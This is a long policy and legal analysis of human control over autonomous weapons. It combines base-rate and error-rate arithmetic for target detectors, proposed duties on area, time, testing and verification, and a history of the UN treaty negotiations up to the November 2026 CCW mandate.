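The other calculation shows how far a reviewer can trust an alarm. Suppose the commander's munition searches a district with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones. Its detector recognises 95 per cent of the military vehicles (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 95 per cent of the civilian ones (its specificity).

- Military vehicles that set off an alarm: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
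- Civilian vehicles that set off an alarm: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5
- Share of alarms that are right: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49.5) = 16 per cent

A detector that most people would call 95 per cent accurate is wrong about five of every six vehicles it picks out, simply because there are so many more civilian vehicles for it to be wrong about. The same detector does far better where military traffic is common:

| Military vehicles among 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
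|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

So choosing where to use a system achieves much of what people tend to expect from the operator, and a single accuracy figure provides little information. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, but a reviewer would also need to know how its errors divide between missed targets and false alarms, and how common real targets are in the area.

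How much a human check helps here depends on how far the reviewer's mistakes differ from the detector's. If a reviewer examined all 59 alarms, was as accurate as the detector and made mistakes independently of it, they would approve strikes on about 9 of the military vehicles and 2.5 of the civilian ones. About 78 per cent of the approved strikes would then be right, up from 16 per cent, although more than one in five would still hit a civilian vehicle. The improvement shrinks if the reviewer looks at the same blurred image and is confused by the same features. If their mistakes are identical to the detector's, the improvement disappears and the reviewer approves strikes on all 49.5 civilian vehicles.

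### Four conditions that an inspector could measure

The failures in these cases differ, but they suggest that a person needs four things to add anything to a machine's proposal. Each leaves traces that an outsider could check.

Review time is the easiest evidence to record. A system can log how long each reviewer had a target open and how many they handled in a shift, and an army can work out in advance how many reviewers it needs for its planned pace. The time needed depends on the task. A gun that must stop an incoming missile leaves no time for review, so its crew has to do the thinking before switching it on. Some researchers hope to speed operators up with neural devices, but faster reading would not have helped anyone at Minab whose only record was wrong. Review time also proves little by itself, because an operator can keep a picture open for ten minutes without paying attention to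 it.

Independent information means at least one source that the machine did not use for its proposal, recent enough to reveal a change. In the Tornado case, reviewers would have needed the wider air picture, and in the school case, a fresh look at a satellite image. An inspector can count the approvals that relied on a second source and check how old that source was. Reviewers must also know which source each finding came from. The *Washington Post* found that senior Israeli commanders received reports that did not say whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human analyst, so the commanders could not have known when two apparently separate findings were the same one.

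Understanding a system includes knowing what it measures, what it confuses, and how often its alarms are right where it is used rather than in testing. The cadets' results suggest that people can use such information when they get it. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to catch stale records misunderstood what it did, and a short written test might have revealed this before the war. A harder test is to put known false targets in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports do by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. This test should run throughout a deployment, since reviewers' behaviour can change over time, as the Kentucky judges' did.

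Authority to refuse is the hardest to measure, because almost every operator has it on paper. An inspector would have to compare the refusals with the false alarms expected in that place. In the district with 10 military vehicles, a careful reviewer should turn down about five proposals in six. If, according to the logs, reviewers there turned down only one in twenty, they were not really checking or felt unable to say no. On the road where half the traffic is military, refusing one in twenty would be about right. The inspector would also have to find out whether those who refused were overruled by a superior, had a quota to fill, or were taken off the job.

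## Turning human control into specific duties

An operator can check a target that a machine proposes if they have time, fresh information, an understanding of the system and the authority to refuse. But when the commander's loitering munition finds a truck after 70 minutes, nobody checks the target unless someone happens to be watching. Duties to keep that strike under human control therefore have to apply earlier, to the people who design, test and buy the munition, train the staff and order the launch.

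The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS contains the fullest list of such duties. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states "should" take to ensure it. Governments and campaigners disagree about the list's legal weight. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said in September 2026 that references to control and judgement create no standards beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign coalition, wants the measures on reviews and testing to become legal rules. The disagreement matters less where a measure only spells out an existing duty, because a state that ignores the measure may breach the duty anyway.

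### Limits on targets, area, time and engagements

The text asks states to ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also calls for a defined perimeter. These limits support the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks, because a commander who cannot tell what a weapon might hit cannot direct it at a military objective. They also make proportionality easier to assess, because they leave fewer possible strikes to weigh.

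The text sets no numbers, however. A commander could claim to comply with limits of 20 square kilometres and two hours, or of 2,000 square kilometres and a week. Treaties do sometimes set numbers. The ICRC points to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts certain munitions from its ban only if they contain fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single object. Inspectors can check a number easily, but a single area limit would suit few places, because 20 square kilometres of empty desert may be safer than one city street.

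The effect of a limit on engagements also depends on what counts as an engagement. If the limit applies to each munition, an army can launch fifty munitions with one strike each and stay within it. The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a specific object as a separate attack. The Netherlands-based researcher Jonathan Kwik would instead decide whether strikes form one attack by how close they are in time and space, according to the Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests*. The count also affects how proportionality is assessed. In the ICRC's view, a commander who sends munitions against several radars to open a path through an air-defence system may consider what each strike contributes to the whole, but must weigh unrelated strikes separately.

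### What a smaller area and a shorter time achieve

Suppose there are two civilian trucks per square kilometre, and the munition mistakes 1 per cent of them for army trucks. The expected number of errors is the density multiplied by the area and the error rate:

- Over 20 square kilometres: 2 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.4
- Over 5 square kilometres: 2 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.1

At an expected 0.4 errors per launch, ten launches like this would produce about four false matches if the munition examined every truck once. Cutting the area by three quarters cuts the expected errors by the same proportion.

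This leaves out the trucks that arrive later. Suppose one truck in ten is moving, at 40 kilometres an hour straight across a square search area, and new trucks replace those that leave. Over two hours, about 72 more trucks enter the larger area, so the munition encounters 112 instead of 40.

| Area | Search time | Trucks at launch | Trucks arriving later | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km² | 2 hours | 40 | 72 | 1.12 |
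| 5 km² | 2 hours | 10 | 36 | 0.46 |
| 20 km² | 10 minutes | 40 | 6 | 0.46 |
| 5 km² | 10 minutes | 10 | 3 | 0.13 |

Arrivals depend on the length of the boundary, so cutting the area to a quarter only halves them. In this example, searching the large area for ten minutes is as safe as searching the small one for two hours, and the commander needs to limit both the area and the search time to get close to the original estimate of 0.1. The munition has one warhead, so it can hit only one civilian truck. But with 1.12 expected errors, the chance that at least one civilian truck will match is about two in three, unless an army truck comes along first.

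The sum also assumes that mistakes are independent and equally bad. If the munition always mistakes one model of lorry for an army truck, and a local dairy uses that model, the real error rate on that road will be far above 1 per cent. The munition may also get another chance to be wrong each time it looks at the same vehicle. The sum counts a lorry carrying twenty people the same as an empty one, and it ignores bystanders.

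No rule sets how many expected errors make a launch unlawful. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, which would surely rule out a launch with 1.12 expected errors and probably one with 0.4. It also considers a launch indiscriminate if the user does not know what else could trigger the weapon, so a commander who had never seen an error rate could not lawfully launch. A military lawyer might reply that drone pilots also mistake lorries for army trucks, so the weapon's error rate should be compared with theirs. That comparison is reasonable only if the army has measured the pilots' error rate.

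### Keeping the weapon within what the commander approved

The commander's assessment applies to a munition with particular settings. Under the text, states should therefore ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. After such a change, the advance judgements on distinction and proportionality and the legal review would no longer apply to the weapon as modified.

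The rule's weak point is the word "significantly". If the munition lowers its match threshold from 95 to 90 per cent resemblance, the change looks small but could double the false matches. The rule also does not help when the settings stay the same and the traffic changes. The ICRC warns that new behaviour can emerge from the interaction of munitions in a swarm, perhaps without a change in any one munition's settings. Read strictly, the rule could even prevent a munition from shrinking its search area when it detects buses. It would be better to let a system tighten its limits by itself but require a person to loosen them.

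The text also requires that people be able to deactivate a system in time, "and/or" that the system have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Deactivation serves the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The "and/or" weakens this considerably because a self-deactivation mechanism alone would meet the requirement. For example, a timer that ends the search after two hours would not protect a family whose lorry matches the target profile after 70 minutes.

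The ICRC therefore does not accept that such a mechanism alone fulfils the duty to take precautions. It wants users to be able to monitor and stop their weapons, and would require weapons that do not allow this to destroy or neutralise themselves, with a backup. Governments agreed to a similar rule in 1907, when they required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. But a weapon that destroys itself above a village can harm the people below. The word "timely" is also difficult to apply, since an operator may have a few seconds between the weapon matching a target and hitting it, and communication delay takes up part of that.

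### Duties of commanders, testers and trainers

The text requires a responsible chain of command to operate the weapon and a person to assess the legal obligations. Additional Protocol I already requires armed forces to have a command that answers for its subordinates' conduct, and commanders to prevent and punish breaches. The chain-of-command requirement can fail because every regular army already has one, even when nobody in it understands the weapon. It would achieve more if it required a named officer to have the test results and local traffic information before launch, and the power to refuse the launch.

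Testing supports the legal review of weapons and the ban on those that are indiscriminate by nature. The text calls for realistic simulations and for a new review after changes that significantly affect how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. A test can mislead if its data share a flaw with the training data. In a well-known, possibly untrue story, a neural network seemed to tell friendly from enemy tanks but had learned to recognise the weather in the photographs.

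Confirming a low error rate also takes many trials. Testers would need about 300 independent trials with civilian trucks, all without error, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate of wrong matches is below 1 per cent, because a munition that wrongly matched one truck in a hundred would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. To show a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 30,000 error-free trials. If the manufacturer then updates the recognition software, the earlier trials are weak evidence about the new version.

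Training serves the duty to take precautions, since people cannot allow for weaknesses they don't know about. Under the text, personnel should understand the instructions and what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in the expected circumstances. Training fails when it covers an old version of the software or only teaches which buttons to press in what order. The text also calls on states to prevent automation bias as far as possible but does not specify how. One way would be to regularly show operators known false targets.

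Understandable interfaces help operators meet their duties to verify targets and cancel attacks, and they help investigators afterwards. Amoroso and Tamburrini divided understandability into two requirements. Interpretability means that people can grasp the information the machine is using, and explainability means that the machine can show why it proposed a target. An operator who sees only "96 per cent" can merely accept or reject the number, but one who sees a picture of the lorry and the features that matched can judge whether the match is right. In 2019, Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledged that engineers could not yet make the more advanced learning systems explainable enough. An interface is also useless during the mission if the link is down or nobody is looking at the screen.

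Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes the interface and training measures because they give users a "functional understanding" of the weapon. The ICRC's comparison with guided bombs helps show what that means. A commander need not understand the electronics of a laser-guided bomb but has to know that smoke can defeat it. A commander using the munition would likewise need to know that it confuses long farm lorries with army trucks, especially at dusk.

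### The ICRC's two additions

Most of these measures restrict how people use a weapon. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed two additions to the group's draft that would settle some questions before a weapon is used. One would prohibit developing or using systems triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile represents people. The other would allow the remaining systems to target only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

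The ban borrows its wording from the treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. An army that used such weapons in swarms could leave no survivors, an outcome the law forbids armies to intend or threaten. The ICRC also warns that police forces and criminals might use the weapons once they exist. It wants the ban adopted early because the treaties that worked best, such as the one on blinding lasers, prohibited weapons before armies had used them.

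The ban would not protect soldiers inside a tank, because the profile describes the tank. Manufacturers might also try to evade it. A munition that searched for rifles would in practice target the people holding them, but its manufacturer might argue that the profile represents only an object. The words "otherwise represents" a person may be broad enough to cover such a munition, but an explicit provision would be safer.

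The ICRC illustrates the second proposal with a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout, whereas a tank very rarely becomes a civilian object. The December text already limited weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC reads as the same restriction. But "military objects" is not the Protocol's term, and a government could argue that a requisitioned lorry is one while soldiers are using it.

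This restriction probably reduces expected errors more than any limit on area or time, because it lowers the error rate by which the other factors are multiplied. If civilian trucks matched the profile of a purpose-built army vehicle only once in 10,000 encounters, the 112 that the munition meets in two hours would produce about 0.01 expected errors instead of 1.12.

The rule would burden armies whose enemies use civilian equipment. A commander could attack requisitioned lorries only with a weapon for which a person picks the target, which seems bearable. Air defence is harder, because a commercial quadcopter carrying a grenade is arguably a military objective by use and not by nature. On a strict reading, a gun could not fire at one automatically, even though there may be only seconds to react and there are often no civilians nearby. A narrow exception for defence against incoming drones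 would solve this without also allowing automatic attacks on lorries.

### One rule for every weapon, or a strict default

The ICRC's additions would apply to every autonomous weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini find in *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems* that each of several ways to write the remaining control requirement as a uniform rule fails in some cases. Confining a weapon to a preset box is too permissive where civilians may enter, and denying it any autonomy over targets is too strict for guns such as the Phalanx. Requiring a supervisor for every weapon would not stop manufacturers from building weapons too fast to supervise.

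The rolling text avoids the problem by requiring "context-appropriate" human control. This standard can apply to every weapon, but it lets each government decide what the context demands.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would instead keep their strict default, under which a person chooses each target, and write every agreed exception as an if-then rule. The "if" part describes the mission (defensive or offensive, against planned or unexpected targets, with or without people in them), its location, and how the weapon works, for example whether it loiters or learns. The "then" part sets the minimum level of human control.

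For the commander's munition, all the answers support the default, because the mission is offensive, the trucks have drivers, civilians use the roads and the weapon loiters. For a Phalanx firing at missiles on the high seas, they support supervision. Trophy, an Israeli system that protects armoured vehicles by shooting down incoming rockets, could also operate under supervision, except where there are many civilians.

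The main advantage of a strict default is that, when governments cannot agree, a state that wants more autonomy has to persuade the others first. Under "context-appropriate" control, disagreement leaves each army free to do what it thinks best. The strictness is also the main obstacle, because the states with the most advanced weapons would have to accept a rule that starts by prohibiting many of them. They would also argue about the categories. An army could call a gun on a tank defensive because it shoots only at incoming rockets, or offensive because the tank is advancing.

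### Putting the measures in order

Neither a default nor a list of measures tells a commander what to do first. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, looked for the common elements in proposals published between 2013 and 2021 and arranged them in the order in which armies plan attacks:

1. Awareness: the commander learns how the weapon works, what the place is like, and how the weapon will react to that place and to enemy countermeasures.
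2. Weaponeering, the military term for matching a weapon to a target: the commander decides whether to use this weapon at all.
3. Context control: the commander restricts the targets, area and time, closes roads if possible and, where there is a link, arranges supervision.
4. Prediction: awareness and context control together allow the commander to foresee the likely effects.
5. Accountability: because the commander knew the risks and chose the weapon and its limits, a court can connect that person's knowledge and acts with the result.

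The order matters because a gap at one step affects later ones. If the commander does not know how often the munition misidentifies lorries, no time limit will make its effects predictable, though a much stricter one can partly compensate. Kwik calls the decision not to use a weapon the ultimate form of control, but a checklist of technical features can easily omit it. What the army learns after a strike informs the next decision, so if the remains show that the munition hit a farm lorry, the next commander must know.

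The scheme records what its sources have in common, so it cannot settle their disputes. Kwik included a live link but noted open disagreement about whether it is necessary. The scheme also does not specify how much awareness is enough, or bind the engineers who decide what a commander will be able to find out. Kwik's *Risks to IHL Compliance* (2026), a presentation, describes developers struggling to turn abstract legal norms into specifications and reviewers overlooking relevant factors.

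UNIDIR tries to make the norms less abstract with concrete cases. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published in June, is the "field manual" that UNIDIR (2026) had announced. It describes possible uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and in civil wars. Facilitators can add a country's own doctrine, rules and weapons to a scenario and vary the circumstances, and questions guide participants through the law. UNIDIR ran four workshops with these scenarios during the September 2026 session, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

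The compendium deliberately gives no legal conclusions. Persi Paoli and colleagues explain that many disputes about autonomous weapons are older disputes about the law of war, which the new weapons amplify, and that governments may agree on practical measures before they agree on interpretation. Two armies working through the scenarios can therefore discover that they would set different limits for the same road, and have to explain why, but the exercise cannot show that either limit is lawful. A government could still publish its answers, and others would learn far more from them than from a promise of "appropriate" control.

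### Who has to prove compliance

Under the rolling text, states mostly check their own compliance. Each state conducts its own legal reviews, investigates possible violations through "internal mechanisms", and chooses whether to share its practices with other states. The text does not provide for outside inspectors.

Before a launch, the burden of proof falls on the attacker, who must do everything feasible to verify the target. After an unlawful strike, it largely moves to the other side. A prosecutor must prove a commander's guilt, and a state that alleges a breach must normally prove it, even though the attacker holds the logs and test reports. Courts can make some allowance for this. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, over mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on inference because Albania controlled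 the territory where the evidence lay. A treaty could go further and presume that a state broke the rules if it cannot produce records of the attack.

Verifying compliance before a strike is harder, because a software update may let a munition that required human approval attack without it. Inspecting the munition in a depot therefore reveals little about how it will behave. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is hard to verify for the same reason. Inspectors can recognise an anti-personnel mine by sight, but a drone with a camera may target tanks or people depending on the profile its users load. States are unlikely to show rivals their targeting code, and a rival could not be sure that the code it saw was the code in the field.

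Amoroso and Tamburrini call verification crucial but leave its details open. They suggest that states might have to tell each other which weapons they want to exempt from the default and why. Others could compare these declarations with what a weapon later does, though the declarations prove nothing by themselves.

Inspectors can check some limits without access to software, because engineers can build them into the hardware. A munition whose battery lasts twenty minutes cannot search for two hours, whatever its program, and one with a single warhead cannot strike twice. An owner could later fit a bigger battery, though. Inspectors can also observe behaviour without seeing code, for example in a witnessed test where outsiders bring their own civilian lorries, choose the routes and count the false matches. The result would apply only to the version tested, and an army might worry that the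 test would teach observers how to deceive the weapon.

To link the tested version of its software to the one in use, a state could deposit a digital fingerprint of the software with a neutral body. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the program that changes if the program does. The state could also deposit fingerprints of the munition's logs. The files themselves could stay secret until a disputed strike, when investigators could check whether the files they received matched the deposited codes. They still could not tell whether the logs were accurate to begin with, or whether the munition had run the declared version.

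Buyers have more leverage than foreign inspectors because they can refuse to pay. In a note on UNODA's page, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes procurement as the stage when armies conduct their legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. A defence ministry could require the manufacturer to supply complete test results, tamper-resistant logs and a new error rate with every update. That would give the ministry's own reviewers the evidence they need, and outsiders could at least ask to see the contract terms.

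## Human control in treaty drafting, 2013 to 2026

The December 2025 rolling text set out measures, from limits on area and time to testing and training, that states should take to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". If that phrase expresses a legal duty, the measures are ways to fulfil it, but if it only describes good practice, armies may choose whether to take them. Governments have argued over the wording since 2014, and the expert group spent much of its last week in September 2026 on whether "control" should come before or after "human judgement".

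Negotiators found the idea of human control useful partly because they could discuss what a person must do before a weapon fires without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon was. In 2013 the CCW's parties asked for an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Two years later they still disagreed about the definition. The Washington think tank CNAS (2015) reported that some governments counted many existing drones, others only systems that select and engage targets by themselves, and others only learning machines with human-level cognition. A rule about "autonomous weapons" would have covered much of a modern air force under the first definition and no existing weapon under the third.

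The phrase is also broad enough for opponents of new restrictions to accept. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, Russia called human control an important means of ensuring compliance with the law, but said that states should choose the forms of control and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria, which wants a treaty, said at the same meeting that humans must always remain in control. Both governments could support a report that required control without changing their positions. Ukraine told the expert group that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but warned that some actors could exploit the lack of a definition.

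### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The eleven guiding principles that the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons adopted in 2019 do not contain the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". They require humans to retain responsibility for decisions to use these weapons, and they call for "human-machine interaction" that ensures compliance with the law. The word "control" appears only in a reference to the chain of command and control. "Interaction" is a much weaker word, since a person who approves a machine's choice without examining it has still interacted with the machine.

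By 2021 several governments were defining the weapons they wanted to ban by their lack of human control. Human Rights Watch (2021) describes a joint proposal by Brazil, Chile and Mexico to prohibit systems that lacked human control or were too complex for a person to understand or explain. An informal group of ten states, including Argentina and the Philippines, listed weapons without enough predictability, reliability, oversight or explainability. Such proposals led to the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The General Assembly mentioned this approach in a resolution of December 2024. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* (Perrin, 2025) notes that the resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

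In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the expert group three years to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Chair's rolling text then combined rival terms. Campaigners used "control", the United States used "judgement", and "context-appropriate" resembled the British promise of "context-appropriate human involvement". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the Chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations in 2025 whether the law of war always required direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether "context-appropriate" acknowledged that control could sometimes be indirect, for instance exercised before the system selects anything.

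Most delegations came to accept some indirect control. Drafters then dropped the adjective from the phrase, and the June 2026 draft required only "human judgement and control", with context covered in a separate paragraph on the factors that people should consider. The word "meaningful" had disappeared from the official drafts long before. During the September session, a Korean peace group and a German foundation held a side event whose title, as listed on UNODA's page, included the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

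Support for negotiating on the basis of this text grew as the wording became more cautious. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, counted 42 states in September 2025. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. That is about 55 per cent of the parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority carries no extra formal weight.

### The order of the words

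In the last week of the group's mandate, In den Bosch proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". He also proposed a second sentence that would allow people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. An automatic transcript by the United Nations (2026) records an afternoon of argument about both changes.

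Israel supported the new order because the old one treated judgement and control as a single concept, which strongly suggested continuing human control while a weapon operates. It preferred to count design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain supported the new order for a different reason, arguing that the law of war requires people to make judgements, and that armies put those judgements into effect through many controls, only some of which are human actions. These controls include rules about who may authorise a launch and technical limits in the weapon.

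Pakistan saw a danger in the wording "control and human judgement", because a reader could take "control" to include control by the machine itself. In "human judgement and control", the adjective covers both nouns. Portugal also wanted control to be explicitly human, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) takes the same position. The adjective matters because a state can describe a machine's own abort function as control. In the same session Finland, arguing a different point, said that a weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could abort an attack after direct human control had ended.

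Pakistan also argued that judgement should come first because it determines what the law requires, and control then carries out that judgement. Japan agreed about the sequence but supported the new word order. Canada preferred the old order but would accept the new one if the second sentence stayed, because that sentence left people to decide how much control was needed. China, which had complained in 2018 that the terms were too general, now called human control the core of the provision and supported returning to the old order. Denmark was flexible about the term as long as the text reflected its view that using an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement.

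The second sentence probably mattered more than the order. Norway and Pakistan feared that one determination before launch would satisfy it. Ireland proposed that, however people exercise control, they must retain the capacity to give effect to their legal judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that nobody could do this with an air-defence system that has seconds to react, and Finland said that every weapon reaches a point after which no one can stop it. Norway tried to keep the idea by tying it to moments when the law requires a new assessment.

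These proposals lead to different results in the case of the jammed link, in which the operator sees children in the lorry but cannot call off the strike:

| Proposal | What people must do | Result with the link jammed |
|---|---|---|
| In den Bosch | Determine from the anticipated effects that the use will be lawful | Satisfied if the assessment at launch was sound |
| Israel | No determination for each use, as long as the use complies with the law of war | Adds nothing to the existing law on attacks |
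| Ireland | Judge legality and stay able to act on that judgement throughout | Breached, read literally, as soon as the link fails |
| Norway | Judge legality again when circumstances require it, and be able to act on the result | Breached, because the children are a reason to reassess |

The United States proposed a version in which people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including steps taken before the weapon is used. This is close to its own directive on "appropriate levels of human judgment". Pakistan welcomed part of the idea but objected that care is not the same as capacity. A commander who launches with great care but cannot stop the weapon might still satisfy the American wording.

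The ICRC did not insist on either order. It told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. It shared New Zealand's concern that the Chair's sentence covered only making a determination, when people also have to act on it. The objection seems right, because the duty to cancel an attack would mean little for a commander who had no way to cancel it and was not required to have one.

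The new word order, with "judgment" before "control", prevailed. Türkiye used it in a statement it put on record hours before the adoption, and In den Bosch used it when he presented the result. Human Rights Watch nevertheless summarised the adopted text as affirming that "human control and judgment are required", the reading campaigners had wanted.

### Late deletions

On 3 September In den Bosch circulated a revised draft of the final report. The group adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compared the published version with the June draft and found that these provisions had gone:

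- the requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a system operates;
- the prohibition on using a system whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires;
- the commitment not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that nobody could use lawfully;
- the rule against substantially changing targets or mission parameters during an operation unless a person does so or approves it;
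- the review of modifications that affect how a system identifies, selects or engages targets;
- the limit on the number of engagements that a system may carry out by itself.

The clause on mission parameters may have survived in another form or been cut at the last moment, because Türkiye was still recording its understanding of such a paragraph that evening. Human Rights Watch says the group also cut references to design and development and to ethical considerations.

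The most surprising deletion was the prohibition on weapons with uncontrollable effects, since Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The United States considered the clause redundant because another paragraph already required states to use these weapons lawfully. Israel disputed its content, arguing that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require the attacker to foresee the weapon's effects. These objections are incompatible, because a clause cannot both repeat the law and go beyond it. Austria said that the clause had long been in the draft without any delegation objecting. Deleting it does not change the Protocol, but a government that wants to defend an unpredictable weapon can now point out that the group considered an express ban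 and dropped it.

Predictability posed a real drafting problem. Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "explainable" and "traceable" were unclear. The next day, a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye said nobody could realistically demand absolute predictability from a learning system, and Pakistan replied that nobody was doing so. In a second transcript by the United Nations (2026), Australia, Singapore and Britain proposed putting qualifiers such as "adequately" or "sufficiently" before the disputed words, which would have answered Türkiye's point. According to 한겨레21, none of the four requirements remains in the published report.

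The loss of traceability matters because investigators without records may be unable to tell recklessness from accident. States can still require records in their own procurement contracts, but the text no longer contains an agreed standard that other governments can hold them to.

Removing the limit on the number of engagements was a smaller loss. Norway accepted that the draft's broader term "scale of operation" already covered it. Like Nigeria and the ICRC, it still wanted the specific wording restored, because a weapon that needs new authorisation after a set number of strikes stays closer to its commander's intent.

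Several important parts remained. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report characterises lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the law of war applies to them and requires control and human judgement. It also includes measures to reduce risks over a system's life cycle, and requires that people can understand a system's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which partly makes up for the missing words on predictability. The report also keeps provisions on legal reviews and accountability and, according to Human Rights Watch, restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law.

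Human Rights Watch wrote that the group had narrowed the report's legal scope from all international law to international humanitarian law alone. In den Bosch described a broader scope, saying that control and human judgement serve compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United States had proposed nearly the same phrase for a neighbouring paragraph. Norway understood the US phrase to include human rights law wherever that applies in war, and a legal institute from the Asia-Pacific region said it would also cover arms control treaties.

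In den Bosch's account is probably more exact, because his phrase matches a proposal that several delegations supported as a compromise. It also better supports the argument that the right to life requires a human decision on the battlefield. On either account, however, the requirement does not cover police use of an autonomous gun in peacetime.

### A mandate to "elaborate"

In den Bosch's group had asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, to endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported in March that In den Bosch no longer thought this realistic. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous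 Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries favoured binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, cites diplomats who said Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The delegates argued for hours over a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

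The most important word was the mandate's verb. Some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters, and the parties settled on another term. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the replacement as "develop", while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a mandate to "elaborate". The expert group has two years for this work and will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

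The choice of verb need not prevent a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee produced a binding treaty. But its mandate was to write a convention, whereas the CCW group's is only to write an "instrument". The group's new mandate goes further than its last one, which asked only for elements of an instrument, but a government that opposes binding rules can still take part for two years without conceding anything.

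Thöni called the outcome a significant achievement and said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can regulate. Nakamitsu also called it a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, though she regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention. The ICRC said governments had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

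The new mandate keeps the consensus rule, even though each CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia could therefore block a protocol on autonomous weapons that it would never have had to join. A state would most likely do so because a protocol can influence armies, courts and arms buyers even in countries that do not join it.

A SIPRI researcher argued in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that governments are wrong to think they must choose between a binding treaty and nothing, since policymakers are considering a range of options. A non-binding document could contain more detail than a treaty, for example on the error rates that an army should measure before a launch. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The weakness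 of non-binding rules is that the states most likely to ignore them are also the ones that oppose anything stronger.

### Creating a duty or declaring one

A treaty could create a duty of human control or declare one that already exists. If the duty already exists, it binds every state now, and a treaty would only make it more precise. If a treaty has to create it, the duty will bind only the states that join and will not apply to attacks that took place before the treaty entered into force.

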